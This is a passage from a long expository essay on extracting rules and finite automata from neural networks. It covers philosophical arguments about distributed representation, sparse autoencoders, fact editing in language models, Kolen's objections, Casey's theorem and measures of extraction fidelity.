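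The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a test that doesn't require separate parts. On this test, a belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 wouldn't have called if they hadn't believed there had been a crash, but would still have called if they hadn't believed that cats have fur. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, answered with the case of Clouseau. Perhaps the belief about the train convinced Clouseau, but the belief about the hotel would have convinced him without it. Clark's test then gives the wrong result, because Clouseau would have drawn the same conclusion without the belief that caused it.

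This is a good objection to Clark's test, but it doesn't show that the question has no answer in a network. Unlike with Clouseau, an experimenter can change a network's inner states while it computes an answer. Backup causes can still mislead the experimenter. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer often compensated.

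In the same paper, Stich retreated from part of the original argument. He now doubted that "there are no beliefs" would be either true or false if folk psychology turned out to be badly mistaken, because people's intuitions don't settle what a word refers to once the theory behind it fails. That doubt matters little for rule extraction, where the issue is whether a network has separate causes, not whether the word "belief" refers to anything. Others held that having a belief depends only on how someone behaves, so no discovery about inner mechanisms could show that beliefs don't exist. That reply resembles Craven's definition of extraction, and both leave the network's reasoning unexplained.

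Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, found a gap in the argument. Ramsey and colleagues move from "no discrete part of the network represents this proposition" to "the representation of this proposition causes nothing". The second statement follows only if something spread over many parts can't be a cause, and they never argue for that. Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which causes the disease even if its chemical structure has no special significance in biochemistry. The example is a poor one, because biochemists had known since the 1950s that the disease comes from a change to a single amino acid in haemoglobin. The temperature of a gas would have been a better one, since it isn't a separate part of the gas but raising it can burst the container. Even so, her point shows only that distributed items can have effects, while Clouseau's case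 requires two items in the same network to have effects independently of each other.

In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), Forster and Saidel presented a network whose distributed representations, they said, can act separately. They disputed the idea that if the units and connections behind one representation are active, every other representation that uses them must be active too. Egan describes theirs as a very simple network in which a single distributed representation can be added or deleted. Defenders of the original argument replied that no part of this network both is truly distributed and acts separately.

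### Sharing weights without losing separateness

That reply conflates two properties that Haybron (2000) distinguishes in *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks*. Storage is distributed if each item involves many units. It is superposed if the same units and weights store the information for several items, as Stich (1994) explains in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*. Haybron argues that if there is a problem with explaining a network's behaviour by particular stored items, it comes from superposition rather than distribution.

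Superposed items can still be separate, as a unit with two inputs and no threshold shows. Its output is the weighted sum of its inputs. It stores answers for three items, each of which is a pattern over the two inputs:

| Item | Input pattern | Output with weights 3 and 1 | Output with weights 4 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Q | 1, −1 | 2 | 2 |
| R | 1, 0 | 3 | 4 |

Each weight contributes to the answers for both P and Q, so the storage is distributed and superposed. Yet adding 1 to each weight changes the answer for P but not the answer for Q, because the two effects cancel out for Q.

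R's pattern is halfway between the patterns for P and Q, so its output is always the average of theirs, and no choice of weights can change P's output without changing Q's or R's. In general, the output for one item can change alone if its pattern isn't a weighted sum of the other items' patterns. A unit with n weights can hold at most n items that are all independent in this sense. With more items, some outputs can't be changed without changing others.

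A little spillover may not change the other answers. If an output of 5 or more counts as "yes" and anything lower as "no", the new weights change P from "no" to "yes", while Q and R remain "no". Network A tolerates small changes in the same way, because any output above 0.9 counts as "true".

### Clusters of hidden activity

Shea looked for separate items in the patterns of activity over a hidden layer. Each input produces a point in a space with one dimension per hidden unit. After training, these points often fall into clusters. Nearby points have similar effects on the next layer, so the network treats inputs in the same cluster alike. Shea proposes that these clusters, rather than single units, are the network's "syntax", meaning the inner items that carry meaning.

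Shea's examples include NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text. Its designers trained it only to pick out individual sounds, but its hidden layer also separated vowels from consonants. If Shea is right, a network's internal representations can have ordinary meanings even when its individual units don't stand for anything a person would recognise.

The clusters help most against the claim that networks with the same knowledge share no feature a theory could name. Shea discusses an experiment in which Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into five colours. The networks had between one and ten hidden units, and the inputs came in four different codes. For each network, Laakso and Cottrell ranked every pair of samples by the distance between their hidden patterns. The rankings were very similar in all the networks with at least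 three hidden units, despite large differences in their weights. These networks therefore share a feature that a theory of units and activations can express, namely which patterns lie close together. But Shea also cites work in which networks trained on the same task arranged their patterns quite differently, so this similarity isn't guaranteed.

Clusters are weaker evidence against the claim that no stored proposition causes a network's answer, because they are temporary patterns of activity, not stored items. A cluster also stands for something like "this is a vowel", which could be a condition in a rule but isn't itself a rule. An extraction method would still have to work out from the weights what follows when the condition holds.

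### More features than units

Ramsey and colleagues saw that single hidden units often have no clear meaning. Researchers now have a more precise explanation, in which a feature of the input corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations, and a network can store more features than it has units by letting these directions overlap. They call this "superposition." A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but if n is large, it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles.

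In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed that very small networks can store more features than they have hidden units. One network had to compress five features into two hidden units and then recover them. When several features were usually present together, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely present, it kept all five and spaced their directions evenly, like the corners of a pentagon.

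Rarity matters because features that are present together can produce a false signal stronger than their own. The strength of a feature's signal depends on how far the hidden pattern extends in that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is present, it gives a signal of 1, its two neighbours give 0.31 and the other two give −0.81. A threshold of 0.4 removes every false signal. But if features 1 and 3 are present together, each gives only 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, gives 0.62, so only the absent feature passes the threshold. This error does little harm if features 1 and 3 hardly ever occur together.

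Directions like these are a good candidate for the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues conceded might exist. Each unit takes part in many features, so inspecting units one by one would not separate the features, but each feature has its own direction. The same geometry also makes features in superposition interfere with one another, so they are separate only to a degree.

### Sparse dictionaries

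Researchers find the directions in a trained network with sparse dictionary methods, most often a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list. It takes a layer's activations x, computes a much longer list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(Wx + b), and rebuilds the activations as x̂ = Df + c. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of D is the direction for one feature. Training reduces ‖x − x̂‖² + λ∑fᵢ, where the first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding and the second keeps most feature strengths at zero.

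In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a small language model and broke a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features. Many were far easier to interpret than the units. Some responded to DNA sequences, and others to legal language or Hebrew text. The following year Adly Templeton and colleagues extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they held its activation at ten times the normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Since changing the feature had such a specific effect on the model's output, the feature is more than a label that observers have attached to the activity.

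The decomposition was far from complete. About 65% of the 34 million features were never active in the researchers' sample. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. At OpenAI, Leo Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced those activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4's performance fell to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power.

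Results from 2025 were more discouraging. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point, and found that just 30% of the features matched. Patrick Leask and colleagues showed that single features could often be divided further, with one for Einstein splitting into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that simple classifiers trained on the raw activations detected harmful requests better than classifiers that used the features, especially when the kind of request was unfamiliar. The team then made this line of research a lower priority. Sparse autoencoders find some directions with real and specific effects, but these results count against treating the features from any one autoencoder as the list of items the network uses.

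A proposition also has more structure than a feature. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". It also matters whether the system treats a proposition as true or as a goal. A rule has even more structure, since it specifies what follows from what. Dictionaries of features contain possible components of rules, but researchers have to establish separately how the network combines them. The symbolic structures that McCoy, Soulos and colleagues reported in language models suggest that researchers can find such combinations too.

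Sparse autoencoders also work on activations, but a network's lasting knowledge is in its weights. In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues proposed dividing up the weights instead. Their method looks for components that add up to the original weights and are each as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any given input. Ramsey and colleagues thought a distributed network lacked components like these, which are idle on most inputs. The method recovered known mechanisms from small networks built to test it, including ones with features in superposition, but this is weak evidence about large models.

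### Changing one fact

Fact editing tests more directly whether one stored item can change without the others. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues, whose work Budding used as evidence of tacit rules, tried it on GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" first looks for where the model retrieves a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicts "Seattle". The paper adds random noise to the model's representation of the words "The Space Needle", which spoils the prediction, and then restores the original activations one at a time to see which ones bring "Seattle" back. Across 1,000 facts, middle layers had a strong effect at the last word of the subject, and most of that effect came from their feedforward parts, which process each word's position separately.

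Next they edited a single weight matrix in one of these layers. They treated the matrix W as a memory that turns a pattern k, which stands for the subject, into a pattern v, which carries what the model knows about it. To install a new fact, they needed a matrix that turns k into a new pattern v*. They used

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where C records which patterns commonly reach the matrix and Λ is chosen so that W′k = v*. This adjusts most of the roughly ten million weights in the matrix, but in a way that has little effect on patterns unlike k. The change from weights 3 and 1 to weights 4 and 2 in the two-input unit is the simplest case of the same formula, with C left out.

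Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 false facts, one at a time, and compared the probability of the new answer with that of the old one:

| Test | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| New answer more probable, original wording | 22.2% | 100.0% |
| New answer more probable, paraphrased wording | 24.7% | 96.4% |
| Correct answer more probable, related subjects | 78.1% | 75.4% |

The related subjects were ones for which the old answer was still correct, such as other places in Seattle. The model seems able to lose one fact much as Henry loses his memory of the keys, even though its storage is distributed and superposed.

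Later work weakened this interpretation. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that knowing where tracing had located a fact barely helped predict how well an edit would work. A successful edit therefore shows that a change at that point can control the answer, not that the fact was stored there.

Edits also tend to be too narrow. Meng and colleagues noted that associations run in one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is in Seattle" separately from "A famous landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle," so changing both takes two edits. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested the consequences of about 5,000 edits. If an edit gives someone a new brother, for example, it should also change the model's answer about who the brother's parents are. The editing methods often failed to make these further changes, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

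This failure matters more for rules than for single facts. If the model applied a general rule about brothers and parents to whatever facts it had stored, the new fact should have led to new conclusions. Perhaps it stores many of the conclusions separately. Or perhaps it has the rule, but the edit takes effect too late in the network for the rule to apply to it. The failed edits alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

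In 2024, Wanli Yang and colleagues reported that a single edit could do much wider damage, ruining a model's general abilities. Akshat Gupta and colleagues traced collapses of this kind to irregularities in the software for Meng's method, and found that a corrected version didn't cause them. In 2025, Yang and colleagues found a more basic problem with the evidence. Many earlier tests had fed the model the correct words of the answer as it went along, so one wrong word couldn't lead to another. When the model had to produce the whole answer by itself, edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. After 1,000 edits in a row, the methods they tested failed drastically.

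Junfeng Fang and colleagues (2025) reduced the damage from repeated edits. Before changing a matrix, their method removes any part of the change that would affect the stored patterns for a large sample of existing knowledge. If K contains those patterns and Δ is the change, the aim is to make ΔK = 0, so that the old patterns give the same results as before. This improved most of the editing methods they tried it with, by more than a third on average. The method relies on the matrix having directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. In the two-input unit, P and Q already use both directions, so the method could not change R.

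## Whether extracted states belong to the network or to the observer

Sparse autoencoders with different random starting points do not all learn the same features, as the arbitrariness argument predicts. Researchers have studied the observer's influence most closely in recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in as they read a sequence. They usually try to extract a finite automaton from these networks.

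### How clustering turns a network into an automaton

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. Its state h is the list of its hidden units' activations, and each new symbol x_t updates the state to h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t). After the last symbol, an output unit accepts or rejects the sequence.

A finite automaton can do the same job. Suppose the task is to accept strings of a's and b's that never contain three a's in a row. Four states are enough. Three record whether the string so far ends in no a's, one a or two a's, and the fourth records that it has already failed. Until the string fails, each a moves the automaton to the next state and each b returns it to the first.

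A network trained on this task has a continuous state, so someone has to decide which points count as the same state. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, describe a standard way to do this. The researcher feeds in many strings, records the network's state after every symbol, and uses the k-means algorithm to sort the recorded points into k groups of nearby points. Each group becomes one state of the automaton. The group that contains the network's starting point is the initial state, and a group is an accepting state if the network accepts most of the strings that end there. To find where a group leads on a given symbol, the researcher checks where its points land after that symbol and takes a majority vote.

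An older method, quantisation, divides each unit's range into equal intervals and treats every combination of intervals, one per unit, as a possible state. With 50 units and two intervals each, there are 2^50 possible states, or about a million billion, although the network visits only some of them.

Both methods depend on a number the researcher picks. The majority vote can also hide differences within a group. If 60% of a group's points go to one group after an "a" and 40% go to another, the automaton includes only the first transition.

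### Nearby points that separate

In *Fool's Gold* (1993), the computer scientist John Kolen gave two arguments against this kind of extraction. The first starts from automata theory, where two states are the same if and only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Clustering instead treats states as the same when they are close together, but nearby states can lead to different outputs later.

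Kolen's example is a network of three smooth units that feed back into one another. Its output is A if the first unit's activation is negative and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 points in a ball of radius 0.01. One step later the points were still close together, but by the seventh step they lay on both sides of the output boundary, so some gave A and others B. By the fiftieth they had spread over the whole attractor, the region in which the network's states end up. This sensitivity to initial conditions is one of the marks of chaos. To an observer who treats the original ball of points as a single state, the output seems random, even though the network's equations are deterministic.

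A simpler system from the same paper shows why this happens. It doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole-number part. It then outputs A, B or C depending on which third of the range the result is in. Starting from 0.300, the system produces 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, then repeats. Starting from 0.301, it produces 0.602, 0.204, 0.408, 0.816, 0.632, 0.264, 0.528 and 0.056. Both sequences output BABCBAB over seven steps, but at the eighth step the first gives C and the second gives A. The gap between the two numbers doubles at every step, so halving the size of an observer's groups delays the disagreement by only one step.

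Kolen concluded that however finely someone divides the states of such a system, the extracted automaton will eventually have nondeterministic transitions that the system itself doesn't have. He added that it is very hard, and probably intractable, to tell a system with a few states and real randomness from one with many states and no randomness.

This is a serious objection to clustering, but it doesn't show that states exist only for an observer, because it relies on a definition of "same state" that doesn't depend on observers or distance. By that definition, 0.300 and 0.301 are different states, and an automaton that merges them is wrong. Once the outputs are defined, the system determines which of its points are equivalent. There may be infinitely many classes of equivalent points, in which case no finite automaton is correct and a good extraction method should report failure.

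### The rotating point

Kolen's second argument does make the result depend on the observer. The example is a white dot on a bicycle wheel that spins at a constant speed. At regular intervals, an observer writes "r" if the dot is in the right half of the circle and "l" if it is in the left half. The record consists of "sentences", each a run of r's followed by a run of l's. Because the halves are equal, the two runs differ in length by at most one, as in rrrrllll or rrrrlllll.

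Across the sentences from wheels of every speed, the runs can be of any length, but the number of l's must nearly match the number of r's. No finite automaton can check this, because it would have to store arbitrarily large numbers. Describing these sentences takes a context-free grammar, which is one level up in Noam Chomsky's hierarchy, a ranking of languages by how powerful a grammar or machine they need. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, each sentence has three runs of nearly equal length, and describing these sentences takes a context-sensitive grammar, another level up. Changing only how the observer divides the circle therefore changes the apparent complexity of what the wheels compute.

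In *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, Kolen and Pollack (1993) concluded that the computational complexity of a physical system "cannot be an intrinsic, objective property". One wheel at one speed produces at most three different sentences, so the unlimited run lengths come from pooling many wheels. To answer this objection, they also described a single system whose rotation speed drifts chaotically. Observing it in the same two ways gave the same two levels of complexity.

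Still, both descriptions of the wheel are true. The observer's choice of regions determines which facts are recorded, but the facts themselves depend on how the wheel moves. Someone extracting an automaton from a trained network has less freedom than this observer, because whoever trained the network already decided which values of its output unit mean "accept". The extractor chooses only how to group the hidden states, and some groupings predict the outputs while others don't. Neither of Kolen's systems takes any input, so they also don't show what happens when a network has to respond to different sequences.

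Kolen accepted that extraction is harmless when an engineer only wants an automaton. The network is then just a way to search for one, and the engineer can throw it away afterwards. Kolen compared this search to linear programming algorithms, some of which move along the edges of the set of possible solutions while others cut through its interior. The engineer can test the extracted automaton by itself, whether or not the network worked in the same way.

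### Does a rock implement every automaton?

Kolen and Pollack linked their argument to a more extreme claim by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In 1988 Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. If he was right, anyone could "extract" any automaton from any network, and would learn nothing about the network by doing so.

Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* with the example of a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Outside influences such as radiation keep changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. If we label its states during the seven minutes s1 to s7, and define A as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B as "s2, s4 or s6", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton does.

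Chalmers replied that matching one run isn't enough. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to go into a B state whenever it was in an A state, however it got there. Putnam's mapping doesn't guarantee this, because slightly different surroundings at 12:03 could have put the rock into a condition that the mapping doesn't cover. The mapping also leaves out any states that the automaton doesn't reach on that run.

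However, Chalmers conceded that the argument is easy to repair for automata without inputs. To implement every such automaton, the rock needs only a clock (a part that reliably goes through a fixed series of states) and a dial (a part that stays in whatever position it is in). He concluded that these automata are too trivial to describe a mind, because they follow fixed paths that never branch.

Inputs make implementation more demanding, since the system has to respond correctly to every input in every state, including inputs it never receives. But a system still implements every automaton that shares its input-output behaviour if it has a dial and keeps a complete record of its inputs, so that every input sequence puts it into a different state. Chalmers's example is a machine that always outputs 0. With a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements an automaton that works out whether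 a number is prime and then outputs 0 either way.

He closed this loophole by considering automata whose states have several parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system and be able to vary independently. Very few systems meet this condition for a complicated automaton. Automata extracted from recurrent networks usually have states without parts, so the loophole remains for them. If a network's hidden state is different for every sequence it reads, that state is a complete record of the network's inputs. Researchers could then map the network onto many different automata with the same outputs, much as an unrestricted mapping can fit any algorithm to a network.

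*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) rejects Chalmers's appeal to what a system would have done in other circumstances. Bishop argues that over a limited period every open system goes through the same series of states as an automaton running a particular program, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. Whatever this implies about minds, it doesn't undermine rule extraction, because people extract rules to predict how a network will treat new inputs, and a match with one past run doesn't help with that.

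Shagrir discusses the related problem that one system can implement several automata at once. This is a problem for the view that a system has a mind because it implements an automaton, but it matters less for extraction. By a standard theorem, all automata with the same input-output behaviour reduce to the same minimal automaton, the one with the fewest states. So if two researchers extract different automata that both match the network exactly, they can merge redundant states and get the same result. But minimisation also removes differences in how systems reach their answers. For example, the automaton that tests for primes and the machine that always outputs 0 reduce to the same single-state automaton. The minimal automaton therefore objectively describes the network's behaviour but may not describe its reasoning.

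### Casey's theorem

The main mathematical reply to Kolen concerns the network's inner states as well as its outputs. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that a recurrent network that robustly performs a finite-state computation must organise its states to mimic those of the minimal automaton for that computation. "Robustly" roughly means that small disturbances to the network's state don't change its answers.

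According to *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, which discusses recurrent networks with smooth units, the theorem requires a separate region of the network's state space for each state of the automaton. These regions don't overlap, and each has a non-empty interior, so it contains more than isolated points. Every point in a region gives the outputs that the automaton would give from the corresponding state. If X_j is the region for state j, and the symbol k takes the automaton from state j to state i, then the network's update for that symbol, f_k, should send all of X_j into X_i:

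f_k(X_j) ⊆ X_i

A smooth version of the looped unit that remembers whether A has happened shows what robustness adds. The unit's new activation is the logistic function of wh + wA − w/2, where h is its previous activation, A is 1 or 0, and w is the strength of both connections. The table compares strong connections with weak ones.

| Input | Strong (w = 10) | Weak (w = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0.00 | 0.50 |
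| none | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| none | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| none | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| none | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| none | 0.99 | 0.52 |

With exact arithmetic, both units retain the memory of A forever. The weak unit's activation is exactly 0.5 until A happens and stays slightly above 0.5 afterwards. But its state for "A has not happened" is a single point, so the slightest disturbance destroys the memory.

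The strong unit tolerates errors of up to 0.1 at every step. With no input, an activation of 0.4 or less leads to one of at most 0.27, so an error of 0.1 can't take it above 0.4. An activation of 0.6 or more leads to one of at least 0.73, which the same error can't take below 0.6. An observer can therefore place the boundary between the two states anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and get the same automaton. By contrast, the smooth three-input unit, which had no loop to pull its activations back towards a few stable values, gave a different rule for each of four cut-offs.

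Casey also argued that a recurrent network with noise in its states can perform only finite-state computations. His original proof was faulty because it used more than his theorem stated. *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular* (Casey, 1998) gives a more general theorem and a corrected proof.

The theorem is conditional, so it doesn't show that any particular trained network computes like an automaton. Kolen's three-unit network doesn't meet the condition, because differences of 0.01 change its output within seven steps. But chaos alone doesn't necessarily prevent extraction, because nearby points that spread apart will still produce the same outputs if they always fall in the region for the same automaton state.

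In 1996 Omlin and Giles, in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, noted that trained networks often do worse on strings much longer than those they trained on, because their learned states drift. They proved that an engineer can avoid this by setting the weights directly. They built a random automaton with 100 states into a network of 101 state units and varied the strength of the connections. Above a strength of 6.3, the network correctly classified all 1,000 test strings, each 1,000 symbols long. Networks with smooth units can therefore show exact finite-state behaviour, but training doesn't always produce it.

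### Checking whether a network has finitely many states

Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, developed a way to test this without choosing clusters in advance. They first divided the states that a network can reach into those it accepts and those it rejects. They then split any group whose points went to different groups after the same symbol, and repeated this until no group needed splitting. They proved that if the process stops, the groups form an automaton that matches the network exactly. If it never stops, the network isn't behaving like a finite automaton.

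A computer can check only a limited number of points, so they ran the test on a grid of 200 by 200 points and again on one of 500 by 500. If the finer grid produced a similar or smaller automaton, they took the network to be finite-state. If it produced a dramatically larger one, they took the network not to be finite-state. They stressed that this was strong evidence but not a proof.

They trained a network with two hidden units on each of the seven Tomita languages, a standard test made up of simple sets of strings written with two symbols. The table shows the number of states found soon after each network had learned its examples.

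| Language | 200 × 200 grid | 500 × 500 grid | Minimal automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

With more training, the networks for languages 4 and 6 became finite-state and gave automata with four and three states. The other three networks (for languages 2, 3 and 7) still hadn't become finite-state after 10,000 passes through their examples. Kolen's warning was therefore right for these three. A researcher could have fitted an automaton to their training examples, but it would not have described what the networks were doing.

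The fourth network changed suddenly. After 371 passes it had learned its examples but wasn't finite-state, and the analysis produced automata with up to 2,564 states. One pass later, the analysis stopped after three rounds with the correct four-state automaton. The weights had moved by a total distance of only 0.004. Blair and Pollack used the same procedure on both versions of the network, so the difference came from the network and not from how they divided its states.

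The fifth network's states were scattered with no obvious groups, yet the analysis found a seven-state automaton. Clustering the states by distance might have missed it.

### Dividing states only when the network requires it

Later methods also adjust the division as they go. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) uses L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton through two kinds of query. It is easy to check whether the network accepts a particular string, but much harder to check whether a proposed automaton is equivalent to the network.

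To answer the harder kind, Weiss and colleagues kept a second, rough automaton, made by dividing the network's states into groups. At first, all the states were in one group. Whenever the two automata disagreed about a string, they ran the network on it. If the proposed automaton was wrong, L* used the string to correct it. If the rough automaton was wrong, they split one of its groups. Every state in the final automaton is therefore there because some actual input required it, but agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network.

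The method found the correct automaton for all seven Tomita languages in under two seconds each, from networks with 100 hidden values per layer. In a harder test on 54 random automata, it recovered the exact language the network was trained on for 36 of them. On the ten-state automata in these tests, quantisation often produced more than 60,000 states and still hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

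No finite automaton can recognise balanced parentheses nested to unlimited depth. The automata that Weiss and colleagues extracted from networks trained on this task handled nesting to a depth of eight and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training examples. Their method also found an unbalanced string that one network accepted, even though that network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training examples correctly. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, had perfect scores on its training and test sets but wrongly accepted "25.net". Weiss and colleagues couldn't extract a good automaton from it in the 400 seconds they allowed. The last complete automaton they got had 134 states and was hardly better than guessing.

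Merrill and Tsilivis instead started with too many states and merged them. They ran a network on a set of strings and built a tree with a separate state for each prefix. They then merged two states if the network accepted both or rejected both and their hidden vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. With 300 strings, this method produced the correct automaton for the first six Tomita languages every time and for the seventh in three of five runs. K-means also succeeded on the first six but was only 57% accurate on the seventh.

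Their method still requires someone to choose how similar two vectors must be to be merged. On the language (ab)*, which contains the strings ab, abab and so on, a very loose setting merged so much that the automaton accepted only the empty string. A strict setting left many redundant states, but standard minimisation reduced them to the correct two. An observer's choice can therefore spoil an extraction, although too strict a setting did little harm here.

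### Why trained networks form states at all

Merrill and Tsilivis also noticed that extraction became easier if a network kept training after reaching perfect accuracy, apparently because training merged redundant states. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, studied this process directly. They trained recurrent networks to output whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence was odd or even. One network with 100 hidden units, trained on every sequence of up to ten symbols, was still correct on sequences of up to 10,000.

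They extracted an automaton after each pass through the training data, counting two sequences as the same state when they led to the same hidden vector. At first the automaton grew into a tree with a separate state for each training sequence. Just as the training error reached zero, states began to merge until only a finite number remained. The network then worked on sequences of every length. Standard minimisation reduced this automaton to the expected two states, "odd" and "even".

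The merging followed the definition of a state that Kolen had used against clustering. In all 103,460 pairs of states that merged, both states led to the same outputs, whatever input followed. Van Rossem and Saxe explain this by the smoothness of the network. If two sequences should always lead to the same outputs and the network already handles one correctly, moving the other's hidden vector closer to the first's reduces the error. Their theory predicts that merging needs small initial weights and enough training data, which matches their experimental results. Without these conditions, the network learned its training examples but performed at chance on longer sequences.

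The merging also narrows Chalmers's loophole. As long as every sequence has its own hidden state, the network keeps a complete record of its inputs, and many automata fit it. Once two sequences lead to the same hidden vector, no mapping can put them in different automaton states. Some freedom remains because not all equivalent states merged, which left the trained network with many more than two states.

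These results come mostly from small networks that read short lists of symbols. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extended extraction to networks with very large or infinite input alphabets, such as networks whose inputs are lists of numbers.

### Transformers

Transformers are a harder case because they have no single state that each new symbol updates. When van Rossem and Saxe trained a small transformer on modular subtraction (subtraction that wraps around, as on a clock), its hidden states didn't clearly merge, although its attention patterns did. They concluded that it is unclear how a transformer could develop an algorithm through merging.

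One alternative is to ignore the inner states and study only which strings the network accepts. Da Silva and Yovine (2026) do this for languages with nested brackets in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*. An earlier method for recurrent networks assumed that the network accepts only strings whose brackets match, so it recorded all other strings as rejected without testing them on the network. Da Silva and Yovine test those strings too. If the network accepts even one string with unmatched brackets, no grammar of the assumed kind can fully describe what it accepts.

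For a transformer trained on balanced brackets, the earlier approach produced an automaton with two states, while the later one produced an automaton with 53. The grammars from the two approaches agreed on every sampled string with matched brackets. The difference came from strings that the earlier approach had never tried. The observer's assumption had hidden part of the network's behaviour, which the network's outputs on those strings revealed.

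The figure of 53 isn't a count of states inside the transformer. Da Silva and Yovine represent strings as trees, and several trees can stand for the same string. To avoid duplicates, their method rejects all but one tree for each string with matched brackets, regardless of the network's answer. An ordinary automaton can describe a system that accepts every string with one state, but their method produced 21 states for an artificial system of this kind. At least some of the complexity in their automata therefore comes from how they encode strings.

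## What a faithful extraction has to match

The transformer trained on brackets showed that rules can match a network on the inputs tested and still be wrong about others. Even rules that match a network on every input may reach their answers by different steps. Whether extraction is futile depends a good deal on whether "faithful" rules must match only the network's outputs or its steps as well.

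### Matching the outputs

Behavioural fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules give the network's own output. Zhou writes it as

fidelity = 1 − Prob{x ∈ X : f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)}

where X is the set of test inputs, f_N(x) is the network's output for input x, and f_R(x) is the output of the rules.

The result depends on X as much as on the rules. For example, the three-input unit with threshold 5 fires for "A and at least one of B and C". The 2-of-3 rule is wrong about this unit only when B and C are on without A. The table gives the rule's fidelity for different mixes of inputs, assuming the three inputs vary independently. The last column gives the fidelity of a rule that always outputs "doesn't fire".

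| A is on | B is on, and likewise C | 2-of-3 rule | "Never fires" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% of the time | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 99.9% | 82.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 90% | 27.1% | 90.1% |

The unit and the rules are the same in every row. In the third row, the rules reach 99.1% fidelity, but a rule that always gives the same answer does almost as well. A fidelity score therefore means little without a description of the test inputs and the score of a constant answer. Tests of how often the rules will mislead users should use the inputs the network will receive in practice, and tests for hidden flaws should also include rare combinations.

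### When the network is wrong

Accuracy has the same formula with the correct answer h(x) in place of the network's output. Zhou argues that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. When the network gets a test case wrong, rules lose accuracy if they copy the mistake and fidelity if they correct it. One configuration of an extraction method he had published with colleagues produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and another produced rules with high accuracy and moderate fidelity.

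If the extracted rules are more accurate than the network, their fidelity must fall short of 100% by at least the difference in accuracy. For example, if the network is right on 90% of cases and the rules are right on 95%, the rules must be right and the network wrong on at least 5% of all cases, so the rules' fidelity can't be higher than 95%. Raising it to 100% would lower their accuracy to 90%.

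Zhou concluded that researchers had confused two goals. Rule extraction *using* neural networks aims to produce an accurate system that people can read, and the network is only a tool for finding it. He would drop fidelity as a criterion there. Rule extraction *for* neural networks aims to understand the trained network, and there he would drop accuracy.

Odense describes a learning algorithm, trained on hospital records, that approved discharge for patients with a particularly deadly combination of symptoms. Hospitals had always rushed such patients to emergency care, so the records showed that they usually survived. A doctor could catch this dangerous mistake by reading rules that faithfully included it, but would miss it if the extracted rules were medically sounder than the algorithm.

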